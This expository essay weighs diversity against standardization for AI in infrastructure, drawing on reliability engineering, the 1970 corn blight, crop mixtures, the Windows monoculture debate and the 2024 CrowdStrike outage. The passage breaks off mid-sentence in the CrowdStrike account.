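# Diversity and Standardization in Infrastructure That Depends on AI

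## The tradeoff and the terms needed to state it

Infrastructure means the services that other activities depend on, such as electricity, water, transport, telephone networks and payments. Its operators have long had to decide whether to run one design everywhere or several different ones, and they now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The stakes vary by sector. According to the study, a model failure at a bank may give a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power and water.

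Much of this AI is built on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and many users adapt to many tasks. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an early study of model sharing, gives an economic reason to expect few of them. A foundation model costs so much to build that it must serve many uses to recoup the expense.

Suppose two electricity companies each have twelve control centres. The first runs one AI model in all twelve. The second runs that model in three centres and divides the other nine among three models from other developers. The model both companies use misreads a rare pattern of sensor data and disconnects lines that should stay live.

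Suppose somebody finds the flaw in testing. The first company has less work to do. Its engineers test one fix, install it in twelve centres and know they have finished. The second company has only three centres to repair, but it also has to find out whether its other models share the flaw, which means three more investigations, each with a different developer.

Suppose nobody finds the flaw and the rare pattern arrives. The first company loses all twelve centres at once. The second loses three and can still run its grid, awkwardly, from the remaining nine, provided the other models read the pattern correctly. In ordinary years, however, the second company will have trouble at one centre or another more often, because its four models have four sets of flaws.

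### The terms

The first company has chosen **standardization**, in which many users adopt the same design, component, interface or procedure. The second has chosen **diversity**, the use of components that differ in design, origin or data so that one flaw is less likely to affect all of them.

**Redundancy** means having more components than the task needs, whether identical or different. A pumping station with two pumps of the same make, either of which can do the whole job, has redundancy but no diversity. The second pump protects well against a worn bearing but poorly against a design error, because both pumps contain the error. Software is the extreme case, because a copy of a program reproduces every mistake in it. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives this as the reason engineers who want protection against software faults deliberately make the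 versions different.

A **common-cause failure** is the failure of several components from one shared cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, lists possible causes in its glossary of nuclear terms, among them design deficiencies, manufacturing deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural phenomena. (The glossary reserves "common mode failure" for cases where the components also fail in the same manner.)

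Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on reliability engineering, divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. If a technician misreads a manual and miscalibrates a pressure sensor, the misreading is the root cause. If the same technician calibrates every sensor in the plant, the shared technician is the coupling factor. The typical coupling factors Rausand lists are all similarities: the same design, hardware, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures, environment or location. Sensors from rival manufacturers can still share most of these. The failures also don't have to happen at the same time. In one of Rausand's examples, rising humidity in a room makes every gas detector there more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between failures.

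**Correlated failures** occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Two failures are independent when knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, and the probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Correlation can come from a common cause or from a cascade, in which a failed component shifts its load onto a neighbour, which then fails too. Rausand treats cascades as a separate mechanism from common causes. Using different designs does little to protect a component that is overloaded.

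A **monoculture** is a population in which nearly every member uses the same variety, program or model. The word comes from farming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, apply it to decision-makers, such as employers screening job applicants, who all rely on the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a quick analogy with agriculture should not convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad, though the word often implies it. After examining three objections, they conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. They are writing about hiring, lending and criminal justice, where one worry is that a single algorithm might shut the same person out everywhere. A blackout is a different kind of harm, so their conclusion does not establish how serious a problem monoculture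 is for a power grid, but the claim that it is bad there also needs more support than an analogy.

### Diversity within a system and across a population

Some aircraft carry computers of different designs that check one another's work. This is diversity within one system. The different parts do the same job in the same place, and when one of them errs another can overrule it or take over. (Whether that helps depends on how engineers connect the parts: as backups, in series or as voters.)

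Diversity across a population means that different operators use different systems, and each operator relies on its own. When one operator's system fails, that operator stops working, while the others keep running but do not take over its work.

An industry can have either kind of diversity without the other. Suppose every water utility in a country installs the same two models, one to run the pumps and one to check the first. Each utility has diversity inside its own plant, but the country's utilities as a group are a monoculture, and an input that causes both models to err can stop every utility. If instead each utility runs a single unchecked model, a different one from every other utility, the country has good protection against a total stoppage, but each town is exposed to errors in its utility's model.

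A choice that is prudent for one operator may therefore be bad for the whole system. Bank regulators faced this problem after the financial crisis of 2008. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak's model of bank failure, in which measures that make individual banks safer may make the financial system more dangerous.

### How much a shared cause matters

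A system might have two backup units, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a time the system needs the unit to work. If their failures are independent, both fail at once in one of every million demands.

Engineers commonly allow for shared causes with the **beta factor**, written β: the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In the simplest model such a cause strikes every unit in the group. If each unit fails with probability *p*, then

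P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that the two units fail separately on the same demand. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second about 0.9 in a million. Both units therefore fail together on about 51 in a million demands, roughly fifty times as often as the independent calculation gives.

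Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared term, which adding identical units does not reduce. A third identical unit would lower the figure only from 51 to 50, while cutting β from 5% to 1% would lower it to 11 with just two units. Under this model, an operator who finds that one unit has failed should put the chance that the other has failed too at about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that independence would give.

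A β of 5% is realistic for some equipment. Rausand describes a checklist that engineers use to estimate β for a particular plant. It comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, and its questions, about 40 in all, cover physical separation, training, environmental control, and the diversity of technology, design and maintenance personnel. The estimates range from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. In the two-unit example, a β between 0.5% and 10% means between 6 and 101 double failures in a million demands.

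These numbers are only moderately reliable. Common-cause failures are rare, so there is little data and the estimates rely heavily on expert judgement. The model is also crude. In a group of ten components, it allows either one or all ten to fail, but not three. It also holds the total failure rate fixed, so reducing β in the model raises the rate of independent failures. Rausand says practitioners can correct for this but often forget to.

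Still, the error that the beta factor guards against is real, and differing designs do not remove it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss two versions of a program that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and they call claims that such versions fail independently "rarely (if ever) correct". Experiments found quite strong correlation between the failures of different versions. They also found that systems built from several versions were, on average, much more reliable than a single version, though less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

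### A hundred operators

Within a system, a working backup lowers the average number of failures because it does the failed unit's job. Diversity across a population changes how the losses bunch together but does not lower that average.

Suppose 100 operators depend on outside suppliers of AI models. Each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure stops all its customers. One supplier could serve all 100 operators, or ten suppliers that fail independently could serve ten operators each.

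| In a given year | One supplier | Ten independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of operators stopped | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that any operator stops | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that 20 or more stop | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance that 30 or more stop | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that all 100 stop | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

The average is the same with one supplier or ten. With one, the whole industry stops once a century on average, with no failures in between. With ten, a failure happens about once a decade and nearly always affects only ten operators.

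If a stopped operator always did the same amount of damage, however many others were stopped, the two columns would be equally good. Diversity is better when a large simultaneous loss is worse than the sum of small ones. This is usually true of infrastructure, because ten towns without power can borrow repair crews and generators from ninety others, but if all hundred lose power, they have nobody to borrow from. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of operators stopped, so that ten at once do a hundred times the damage of one. The average damage is then 100 units a year with one supplier and about 11 with ten.

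The preference reverses when the first failure does most of the harm. If all 100 operators hold copies of the same secret data, and a failure at any supplier would expose it, the second row is the relevant one, and exposure is nearly ten times as likely with ten suppliers as with one.

The equal averages also depend on the assumption that the operators' results do not interact. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of selection from a set of alternatives, such as job applicants, they sometimes do. A group whose members all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even when that algorithm is the more accurate choice for any member alone and no unexpected shock occurs. Water utilities that each treat their own supply do not face this selection problem, so the simple table is a fair start for them.

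The comparison favors diversity in one respect, because it assumes that each of the ten suppliers is as reliable as the single one. Standardization has benefits that work against this advantage. Users of a common product pool their testing, so when one operator finds and reports a fault, a single patch can fix it for all hundred. Staff trained on the product can work at any site. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that one operating system run by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators, and also that two varieties are little better than one. Oversight is also easier when every operator runs the same product, because a regulator can compare their incident records directly, and a bad record points to the way an operator runs it.

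Suppose that losing these advantages doubles each small supplier's failure rate, to 2% a year. The average loss doubles to two operators, and the chance of some failure rises to 18%. Customers would notice these increases. Under the squared measure, though, the ten suppliers still cause much less damage than the single supplier, about 24 units compared with 100. They would cause less damage even if each failed six times as often as the single supplier.

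The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If each supplier still has a 1% failure rate, but 5% of its failures come from a cause that strikes all ten, such as an outage at a cloud company that hosts them all, the chance of losing all 100 operators in a year is 1 in 2,000. That is one-twentieth of the risk with a single supplier, but far higher than the last figure in the table. With foundation models, the shared cause may lie inside the products. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a diverse set of models may still share vulnerabilities, because a model trained to imitate a larger one can inherit its exploitable defects.

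## The 1970 corn blight and the biology of diversity

The best-known case against monoculture is the corn blight of 1970, a fungal disease that destroyed about 15% of the United States corn crop that summer. Most of the country's corn plants shared one trait that seed companies had bred into them to save labor.

A corn plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears lower down, so it can pollinate itself. Seed companies have to prevent this, because they make hybrid seed by crossing two inbred lines. For decades they planted the two lines in neighbouring rows and sent crews to pull the tassels off every plant in the seed-bearing rows. The work is slow, and *Transfer of cytoplasmic male sterility to the female parents* (2025) reports that it raises the cost of hybrid seed by 15 to 20%.

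Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or cms-T, made the crews unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its seed parent. Plants with the Texas type produce no working pollen, so nobody has to detassel them. The other parent can supply genes that restore fertility, so the farmer's plants shed pollen normally. Other male-sterile types existed, but according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, the Texas type became popular because it didn't break down in hot weather. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that it was in 85 to 90% of American corn by 1970.

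Companies bred varied hybrids by crossing many inbred lines, but they could put the same cytoplasm into any of those lines. Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, saw the danger in the spring of 1970. In a statement that Shike quotes, he granted that the hybrids varied but warned that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform".

Southern corn leaf blight had until then been a minor disease in the United States. The new strain of the fungus, race T, had extra DNA with genes for making a toxin, according to the US Joint Genome Institute's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus race T strain C4*. The toxin binds to a protein found only in plants with the Texas cytoplasm. The protein then opens pores in the inner membrane of the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, and the cell dies. The male sterility that saved labor is caused by the same protein,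 according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*.

Race T spread through the southeastern states between late February and June, and wind then carried its spores into the Midwestern Corn Belt. Terry Williams, a scientist at the seed company Pioneer, had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that lacked the Texas cytoplasm. Shike reports that the field stood out so much that farmers drove from all over to ask what Williams's father had done differently.

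### The size of the loss and the quick recovery

The July forecast for the 1970 crop was 4.8 billion bushels. Bauer estimates that blight, together with drought in some areas, cut the harvest to about 700 million bushels (15%) below that forecast. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts the loss at about 16%, worth about $8 billion in today's money. Shike gives a much higher figure, 25%.

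The loss was also very uneven. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with its trend over the previous 20 years. Yields fell far below the trend in the southeast and the southern Corn Belt, while the north and west had a normal or good year. Dry weather there prevented much worse losses, according to *Crop Genetic Vulnerability 35 Years after T-Cytoplasm* (Smith, Bubeck and Jones, 2007). Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) defends the usual view of the epidemic but acknowledges that the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage to national yields. More than 85% of the plants were susceptible, but the disease also needed warm, damp weather, so it destroyed about 15% of the harvest.

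American farmers harvested record yields in 1971. Seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed to plant about half the crop, and farmers planted more of it where the blight had been worst. But Bauer calls the weather the most important reason the blight was mild that year. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back. Even so, about 55% of the Corn Belt's corn acreage had slight or mild infection. By planting time in 1972, the industry had returned to detasseling, and race T was no longer a threat.

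### Bad luck or a bad bet

The National Academy of Sciences investigated the epidemic, and Smith and colleagues quote the first lesson it drew: "Genetic uniformity is the basis of vulnerability to epidemics". In the lecture *Diversity*, Iowa State University plant pathologist Browning (1974) compares the crop's trillion nearly identical plants to a dry prairie and race T to the spark.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky disagree with the way textbooks tell this story. They hold that breeders and seed companies made no grievous error, and that the epidemic was an unusual and unlucky result of a technical advance meant to make seed production more efficient. They present the speedy end of the epidemic as a success for careful public research. (Pataky had earlier drawn the usual lesson, telling Shike that without diversity "we are vulnerable".)

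There is good evidence that breeders did not know about the flaw when they adopted the trait. Don Duvick, Pioneer's chief corn breeder, says so in Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984). By the time Hooker noticed symptoms in the fall of 1969, the seed for 1970 was already in the bins.

But there had been earlier warnings. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that researchers had found the mutant fungus in the Philippines in 1961. Then in 1967 and 1968 a different fungus, the cause of yellow leaf blight, attacked corn in Wisconsin. Two plant pathologists there, Deane Arny and Gayle Worf, grew pairs of inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), Worf recalls advising seed producers at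 a meeting in the fall of 1968 to go back to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. A leading distributor of inbred seed rebuked him in front of the group. Researchers later identified the yellow leaf blight fungus's toxin, which according to JGI has exactly the same biological specificity as race T's.

The companies were unlucky that the weather in 1970 favored race T, but their exposure was not only bad luck, because by 1968 the trait was already known to make corn vulnerable to one disease. Worf's proposal was limited, but it would have cost something every year, and a seed producer would understandably resist it over what was then a local problem. Even without predicting race T, though, the companies could have seen that a trait with a known weakness was a poor choice for most of the national crop.

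### Trials of mixed crops

The epidemic cannot show how much a more varied crop would have saved, because there was no similar region growing one, but field trials can make that comparison. In the most famous, reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000), Youyong Zhu and colleagues studied blast, a fungal disease of rice, in the Chinese province of Yunnan. Farmers there prize glutinous rice, which is very prone to blast. The researchers had them plant one row of it for every four or six rows of a generally resistant hybrid, as Borromeo, Leung and Mew describe, and repeated the large-scale test for two years.

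Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe than in fields of that rice alone, and its yield was 89% higher, according to Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute. By the end, the farmers had stopped spraying fungicide. ECHO, an agricultural development charity, notes that the glutinous plants were taller than the hybrids and caught more light in the mixed rows, which may explain some of the extra yield. It adds that some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* reports a later trial with one of the same glutinous varieties, in which the benefit was smaller but still large. Blast appeared on 22% of the glutinous rice grown alone and on 9% of it in the mixture.

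Mixtures slow a disease in two main ways. Susceptible plants stand further apart, so fewer spores reach each one (dilution), and resistant plants catch spores that would otherwise have travelled on (the barrier effect). Suppose each infected plant in a uniform field infects six others. In a mixed field where only one plant in five is susceptible and spores land evenly, each would infect 1.2 on average. Starting from one infected plant, the fifth round of spread would produce 7,776 new infections in the uniform field and about 2.5 in the mixed one. Browning reports that susceptible oat plants had much less rust in a mixed stand than in a pure one.

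Gibson and Nguyen (2020) combined 102 studies containing 2,004 measurements of the effect in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* They count disease-causing fungi and other microbes as parasites.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Result for more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | 55 | About half as much disease |
| Experiments on other hosts | 25 | About 20% less disease |
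| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | No consistent relationship |

The estimated reduction for crops is 51% when averaged over all 235 experiments and 42% when averaged over the 55 studies.

Gibson and Nguyen suggest that crops benefit more because researchers usually know how well each variety resists the disease. They knew this in 54 of the 55 crop studies, and many used it to build their mixtures, but in 22 of the 25 experiments on other hosts they assembled the population without knowing. Genetic differences help only if some of them affect resistance, and a mixture assembled without this knowledge may have few that do. The American hybrids of 1970 were an extreme example, since they had many genetic differences but almost none that affected resistance to the blight.

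In nature, heavy disease can also make a host population more diverse, because parasites that attack the most common type of host give rarer types an advantage. A survey would then find disease and diversity together, even though diversity protects each host.

### The cost to the grower

A mixture also contains plants that are worse than the best variety available. *Mix and manage* reports three years of trials, without fungicide, on wheat blast, another fungal disease. Grown alone, the resistant variety yielded 2,822 kilograms per hectare, the highest figure in the trial, and the susceptible variety yielded 1,357. A mixture of two-thirds susceptible and one-third resistant wheat yielded 1,890. That is barely more than the weighted average of the two pure yields, about 1,840, so mixing gave the susceptible plants little or no protection when disease pressure was high. A farmer who knows which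 variety is resistant, and expects it to stay that way, does better to plant only that one.

Earlier analyses cited by Gibson and Nguyen found that, across many crops, mixtures yield on average only about 2 to 4% more than single varieties, with a larger advantage where disease is common. Growers who plant mixtures also have to obtain several kinds of seed, manage plants that may ripen at different times and sell a mixed harvest. Yunnan's farmers could separate their rice because they harvested it by hand. PANNA, a group that campaigns on pesticides, reports that some wheat growers in the Pacific Northwest of the United States avoid sorting by mixing only varieties that they can harvest and sell together.

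The Japanese prefecture of Niigata took this idea much further. Its Koshihikari rice is known for its taste but is extremely susceptible to blast. Breeders produced lines nearly identical to Koshihikari except in their resistance, and officials tested the new rice against the original in more than 1,200 field trials over two years, partly to satisfy farmers and consumers that it was equivalent. In 2005 Niigata switched its whole Koshihikari area, 94,000 hectares, to a blend of four of these lines. According to *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*, the prefecture grows the original stock of each line separately and blends the seed by weight. Niigata thus standardized nearly everything about the rice and varied only its resistance, which required a central authority.

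### Robert May's limit on complexity

Rice varieties in a mixed field do the same job side by side, while the species in an ecosystem eat, compete with and help one another. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, showed mathematically that having more species does not necessarily make such a system more stable, contrary to what many ecologists had assumed.

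May considered *S* species whose populations are in balance, and asked whether they would return to that balance after a small disturbance. Left to itself, each population recovers at a rate set to 1. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, called the connectance, and the strength of each effect is a random number with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. When *S* is large, the system is almost certain to recover if

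σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certain not to if the left side is above 1. The square root appears because each species feels about *SC* random effects, some pushing its numbers up and others down. They partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. Once that combined push is stronger than each population's own tendency to recover, disturbances grow.

With a strength of 0.3 and a connectance of 0.1, a system of 100 species gives 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, which is below 1, so it is stable. With 150 species, the result is 0.3 × √15, or 1.16, and the system is unstable. The limit at these values is 111 species. A system of 150 could still be stable if its connectance fell to 0.07, so a designer can safely add parts if each part links to a smaller share of the others.

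The model assumes that a balance exists, that disturbances are small and that the species interact at random. Ecologists have mostly challenged the last assumption. When one species eats another, the predator benefits and the prey declines, so the two effects have opposite signs. Allesina and Tang, in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2012), showed that this pairing makes the system more stable. If every interaction is of this type and the strengths follow a bell curve, the left side of May's condition is multiplied by about 0.36, which lowers the value for the 150 species to 0.42, within the stable range. Real food webs also have structure that May's random ones lack. Jacquet and colleagues, in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016), analysed 116 real food webs and found that having more species, higher connectance or more varied interaction strengths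 was not associated with lower stability.

David Tilman's *Biodiversity* (1996) raises the separate problem of what should count as stable. In experimental grassland plots in Minnesota, total plant growth, which may be all that matters to a grazing animal, varied less from year to year where there were more species, but individual species did not become steadier.

May's result therefore refutes the idea that variety makes every system safer, but it does not show that variety is dangerous. It applies most directly to engineered systems whose parts affect one another, and economists and ecologists have since applied similar mathematical models to banks. An electricity company that runs different AI models in separate control centres adds few links between them. But if those models respond to one another's decisions, each new model may add ways for a disturbance to spread.

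### How far the analogy carries

In Rausand's terms, the cytoplasm shared by the corn hybrids was a coupling factor, and a buyer comparing the hybrids by name or by most of their genes would have missed it. Someone buying software from several suppliers can likewise miss a component that all the products contain. The economic pressure is also similar, since each seed company saved money by using the trait while the risk grew with the number of others that used it.

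The analogy is weaker when failures don't spread from one unit to the next. In a field, each plant that escapes infection also doesn't infect its neighbours, so mixing varieties can lower the total amount of disease. The hundred operators in the earlier example don't get this benefit, because their suppliers fail independently. Security experts' comparison of computers to crops works best for worms and viruses, which do spread from machine to machine.

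Crops are also much harder to repair than software. Farmers who learned of the blight in July 1970 could not change the cytoplasm of the plants in their fields, and even by the next spring there was only enough resistant seed for about half the crop. A software supplier can sometimes send a correction to every user within hours. This weakens the case for diversity in software, provided that the supplier finds the flaw in time and the failed machines can still receive the correction. A lost harvest is easier to replace than a lost service. Corn from Minnesota could replace some of the corn that Georgia lost, but a working water plant in one city cannot supply another city that has no pipe to it.

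Finally, pathogens evolve, and a uniform crop speeds up their adaptation to it. Browning describes how Iowa's farmers in the 1940s adopted oats descended from a variety called Victoria for their resistance to rust. These oats came to cover 98% of the state's oat acreage, and then a new disease, Victoria blight, struck them. Within a year the farmers had switched almost completely to descendants of another variety, Bond. A new race of rust overcame those, breeders added another resistance gene, and another race overcame that. In 1957 a colleague of Browning's found a race that could overcome every source of seedling resistance the breeders had. Iowa State then turned to mixtures, which farmers were growing on more than half a million acres a year by 1974.

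Ordinary programming errors do not adapt in this way, and a program does not become more faulty because more people install it. Computer attackers do adapt, and they gain more from attacking a widely used program than a rare one. But they can also study two different programs and prepare an attack on each, whereas a fungus acquires mutations by chance.

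## Windows, CrowdStrike and the software monoculture debate

In September 2003, *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by seven computer security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), argued that running one operating system, Microsoft Windows, on nearly every personal computer endangered national infrastructure, much as one shared trait had endangered the corn crop of 1970. Its publisher was a computer industry trade group that had long criticized Microsoft. The lead author, Dan Geer, worked at @Stake, a security firm that had Microsoft as a client. He no longer worked there the day after the paper's release, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

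### The case against one operating system

The argument against software monoculture starts from the market share of Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. A flaw in Windows therefore affected nearly every personal computer.

An attacker who had to break into those computers one at a time would compromise few of them, but a worm copies itself from machine to machine, so each infected computer attacks others. Geer and colleagues cite Nimda and Slammer, two then-recent worms that spread very fast because the next machine was almost always vulnerable in the same way. Identical spare computers don't protect against a worm because they share the same vulnerability.

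Patches had not solved the problem. By mid-September 2003, Microsoft had released 39 patches that year, about one every six days. When Slammer struck, the patch that would have stopped it was six months old. Many home users didn't know how to install patches, and the operators of critical systems were often afraid to, because a hasty change might break something.

Users could not easily leave Windows because Microsoft tied its Office programs closely to the operating system, and anyone who exchanged Office files with colleagues needed Office too. Geer and colleagues expected this lock-in to keep the Windows monoculture in place, whereas American seed companies had abandoned the Texas cytoplasm within two years of the blight.

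The argument is much weaker where it estimates the number of flaws in Windows. Geer and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones, assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size, and inferred 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That figure comes from a rule of thumb rather than a count of flaws. If it were right, it would also be a reason to avoid Windows at any market share.

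Geer and colleagues' remedies included requiring Microsoft to publish the specifications of its main interfaces and offer Office on rival systems. A specification is a description of what a system must do, and an implementation is one program or device built to do it. With published specifications, other companies could write implementations that worked with Microsoft's. Geer and colleagues also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

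A cap of this kind would limit how many computers a worm can infect, but it would delay a fast worm only briefly. Imagine a network of a million identical computers in which the number of infected machines doubles every minute. The worm reaches half of them in about 20 minutes. If only half the computers are vulnerable, the worm cannot infect the other 500,000. A worm that tries machines at random also succeeds half as often, so the doubling time rises to two minutes and it reaches half of the vulnerable machines in about 38 minutes. Mixing rice varieties can nearly halt a fungus because each infected plant infects only a few others even without mixing, whereas each computer infected by a fast worm can infect many more.

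### The replies

In *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith answers that diversity costs money. Firms standardize to spend less on buying, running and maintaining computers, and many would have to rewrite their own applications for each additional system. He points out that no airline buys as many types of aircraft as it can in case a design defect grounds one of them. He also responds to the biological analogy by arguing that living things differ in their defenses but share much of their basic chemistry because it is efficient, and that computers can likewise share interfaces while differing in their firewalls and antivirus software.

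Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, developed the airline comparison in a debate with Geer at the 2004 USENIX conference. Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any of its planes. Charney granted that an order grounding the 737 would stop the whole airline (Krazit, 2004, *Usenix*), but Southwest accepted that risk to save money.

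Continental Airlines faced a similar choice about its computers after Slammer disrupted its operations in 2003. Andre Gold, its director of information security, told eWeek (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006) that the decision was economic, because the airline would have needed specialized staff for each system. Even a company that can afford such staff may not be able to find them. Weimer (2003) warned on a security mailing list that diversity makes things worse unless a company can afford a workforce equally skilled on every platform.

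Rival systems have flaws too. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, noted that 16 of the 29 security advisories that the Computer Emergency Response Team published in the previous year involved Linux or other open-source products. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) also points out that a company that adds Linux to Windows has to watch for flaws in both. Geer did not dispute this, and told InternetNews that if the monoculture were all Linux, "it would be just as bad". He objected to sameness, so the advisories don't refute his argument, although they do make the estimate of 15 to 35 times as many flaws look doubtful.

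The security consultant Marcus Ranum (2005) called the concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and cited the many versions of Linux as evidence that variety raises administration costs. He also doubted that variety would stop many attacks. In CRN's *Security Guru*, he compares it to planting three strains of corn, which protects a farmer against some diseases but, without a fence, won't stop deer from eating all three.

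Ranum also argued that Windows computers were already a little different from one another. Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 paper's seven authors, came to accept this. His *Software Monoculture* (2010) gives the example of the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. The others had different settings, patches, antivirus programs and firewalls. But according to notes from a talk (chd, 2004), Geer thought Ranum placed too much faith in the diversity of Windows software.

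Several of these replies concern a company running two systems itself, which the cap did not require of every firm. An industry of 20 equal-sized utilities could comply if ten ran only Windows and ten only Linux, and each utility would still need only one set of skills. But somebody would have to persuade ten of them to switch, and each would pay its own switching costs while much of the benefit went to others. Charney had argued that uniform systems are easier to patch. Geer replied that some firms never patch and their infected machines then attack others, which concerned him more than the harm to the firms themselves.

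Charney's objection to the cap itself is harder to answer. He argued that attackers would either learn to attack both systems or cause enough disruption by attacking one. He cited Slammer, which had caused great disruption while infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. He thought real diversity would require thousands of operating systems. Bradner (2004) accepted that ten unrelated systems would cut an organization's exposure to about 10%, but could not see where more than three would come from.

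In CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, who was in the audience, agreed with one speaker that monoculture was dangerous and with the other that its critics had no convincing remedy. In the discussion below his account, he wrote that using a few systems instead of one might make it easier to disrupt the whole network, because a flaw in any of them would give an attacker enough machines. But it would probably reduce the damage from a worm that erases disks, because the worm would reach fewer disks.

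### Three kinds of attack

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers. Two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, gathered experts to assess the risk. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports their findings, which classify attacks by the weakness they exploit.

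| Kind of attack | Weakness it uses | Does diversity help? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in setting up the computer | No. Staff have more setups to get right |
| Technology | An error in the software's design or code | Yes. The error is on fewer computers |
| Trust | One computer's trust in another | No. The attacker has more ways in |

Using several types of computer can give an attacker more ways into a network. Organizations often let the computers inside a group trust one another more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who breaks into one can try to reach the others. If each type of computer has a 10% chance of containing a weakness that an attacker can use, a group with a single type has a 10% chance of letting the attacker in. A group with three types, whose weaknesses are independent, has about a 27% chance. Putting different systems in separate groups that don't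 trust one another avoids much of this problem.

The experts at the workshop advised going ahead with identical desktops because they believed configuration mistakes were the main weakness and thought specialists could prepare one setup with great care. Schneider says they had no data on how common each kind of attack was. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easy mistakes were gone. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) therefore recommends combining a monoculture with "automated diversity", in which a tool makes the copies of a program differ.

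### Address randomization

The best-known form of automated diversity is address randomization, which Microsoft built into Windows Vista. A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered places in memory, called addresses. If the addresses are the same on every computer, an attacker can learn them from one copy of the program and use them to attack any other. With address randomization, each computer picks them at random. The program works as before, and Microsoft still maintains one product with one set of patches.

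With 256 equally likely layouts, for example, an attack that depends on one layout would work on about 3,900 of a million computers. On most of the others, it would crash the program. According to eWeek, the technique would block most attempts to exploit a type of memory error involved in about two-thirds of worm attacks. Geer called Microsoft's decision "total vindication".

It vindicated only part of his case. A crash is much better than a takeover for an office computer, but it may be nearly as bad for a system that must keep running, as Schneider warned the Air Force. The protection is also only probabilistic, and researchers had already defeated several such schemes. Most importantly, the copies differ only in their memory layout. An AI model that misreads a pattern of sensor data will misread it wherever the model is stored in memory, so randomization would not protect the electricity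 company that runs the same model in all twelve control centres from that error.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, millions of Windows computers crashed, though no one had attacked them. They were running Falcon, CrowdStrike's security program, which watches for signs of intrusion. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. To keep up with new threats, CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon files of detection rules, which are data rather than program code.

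CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company had added a new type of rule to Falcon. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of the type, including those in CrowdStrike's automated tests, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it.

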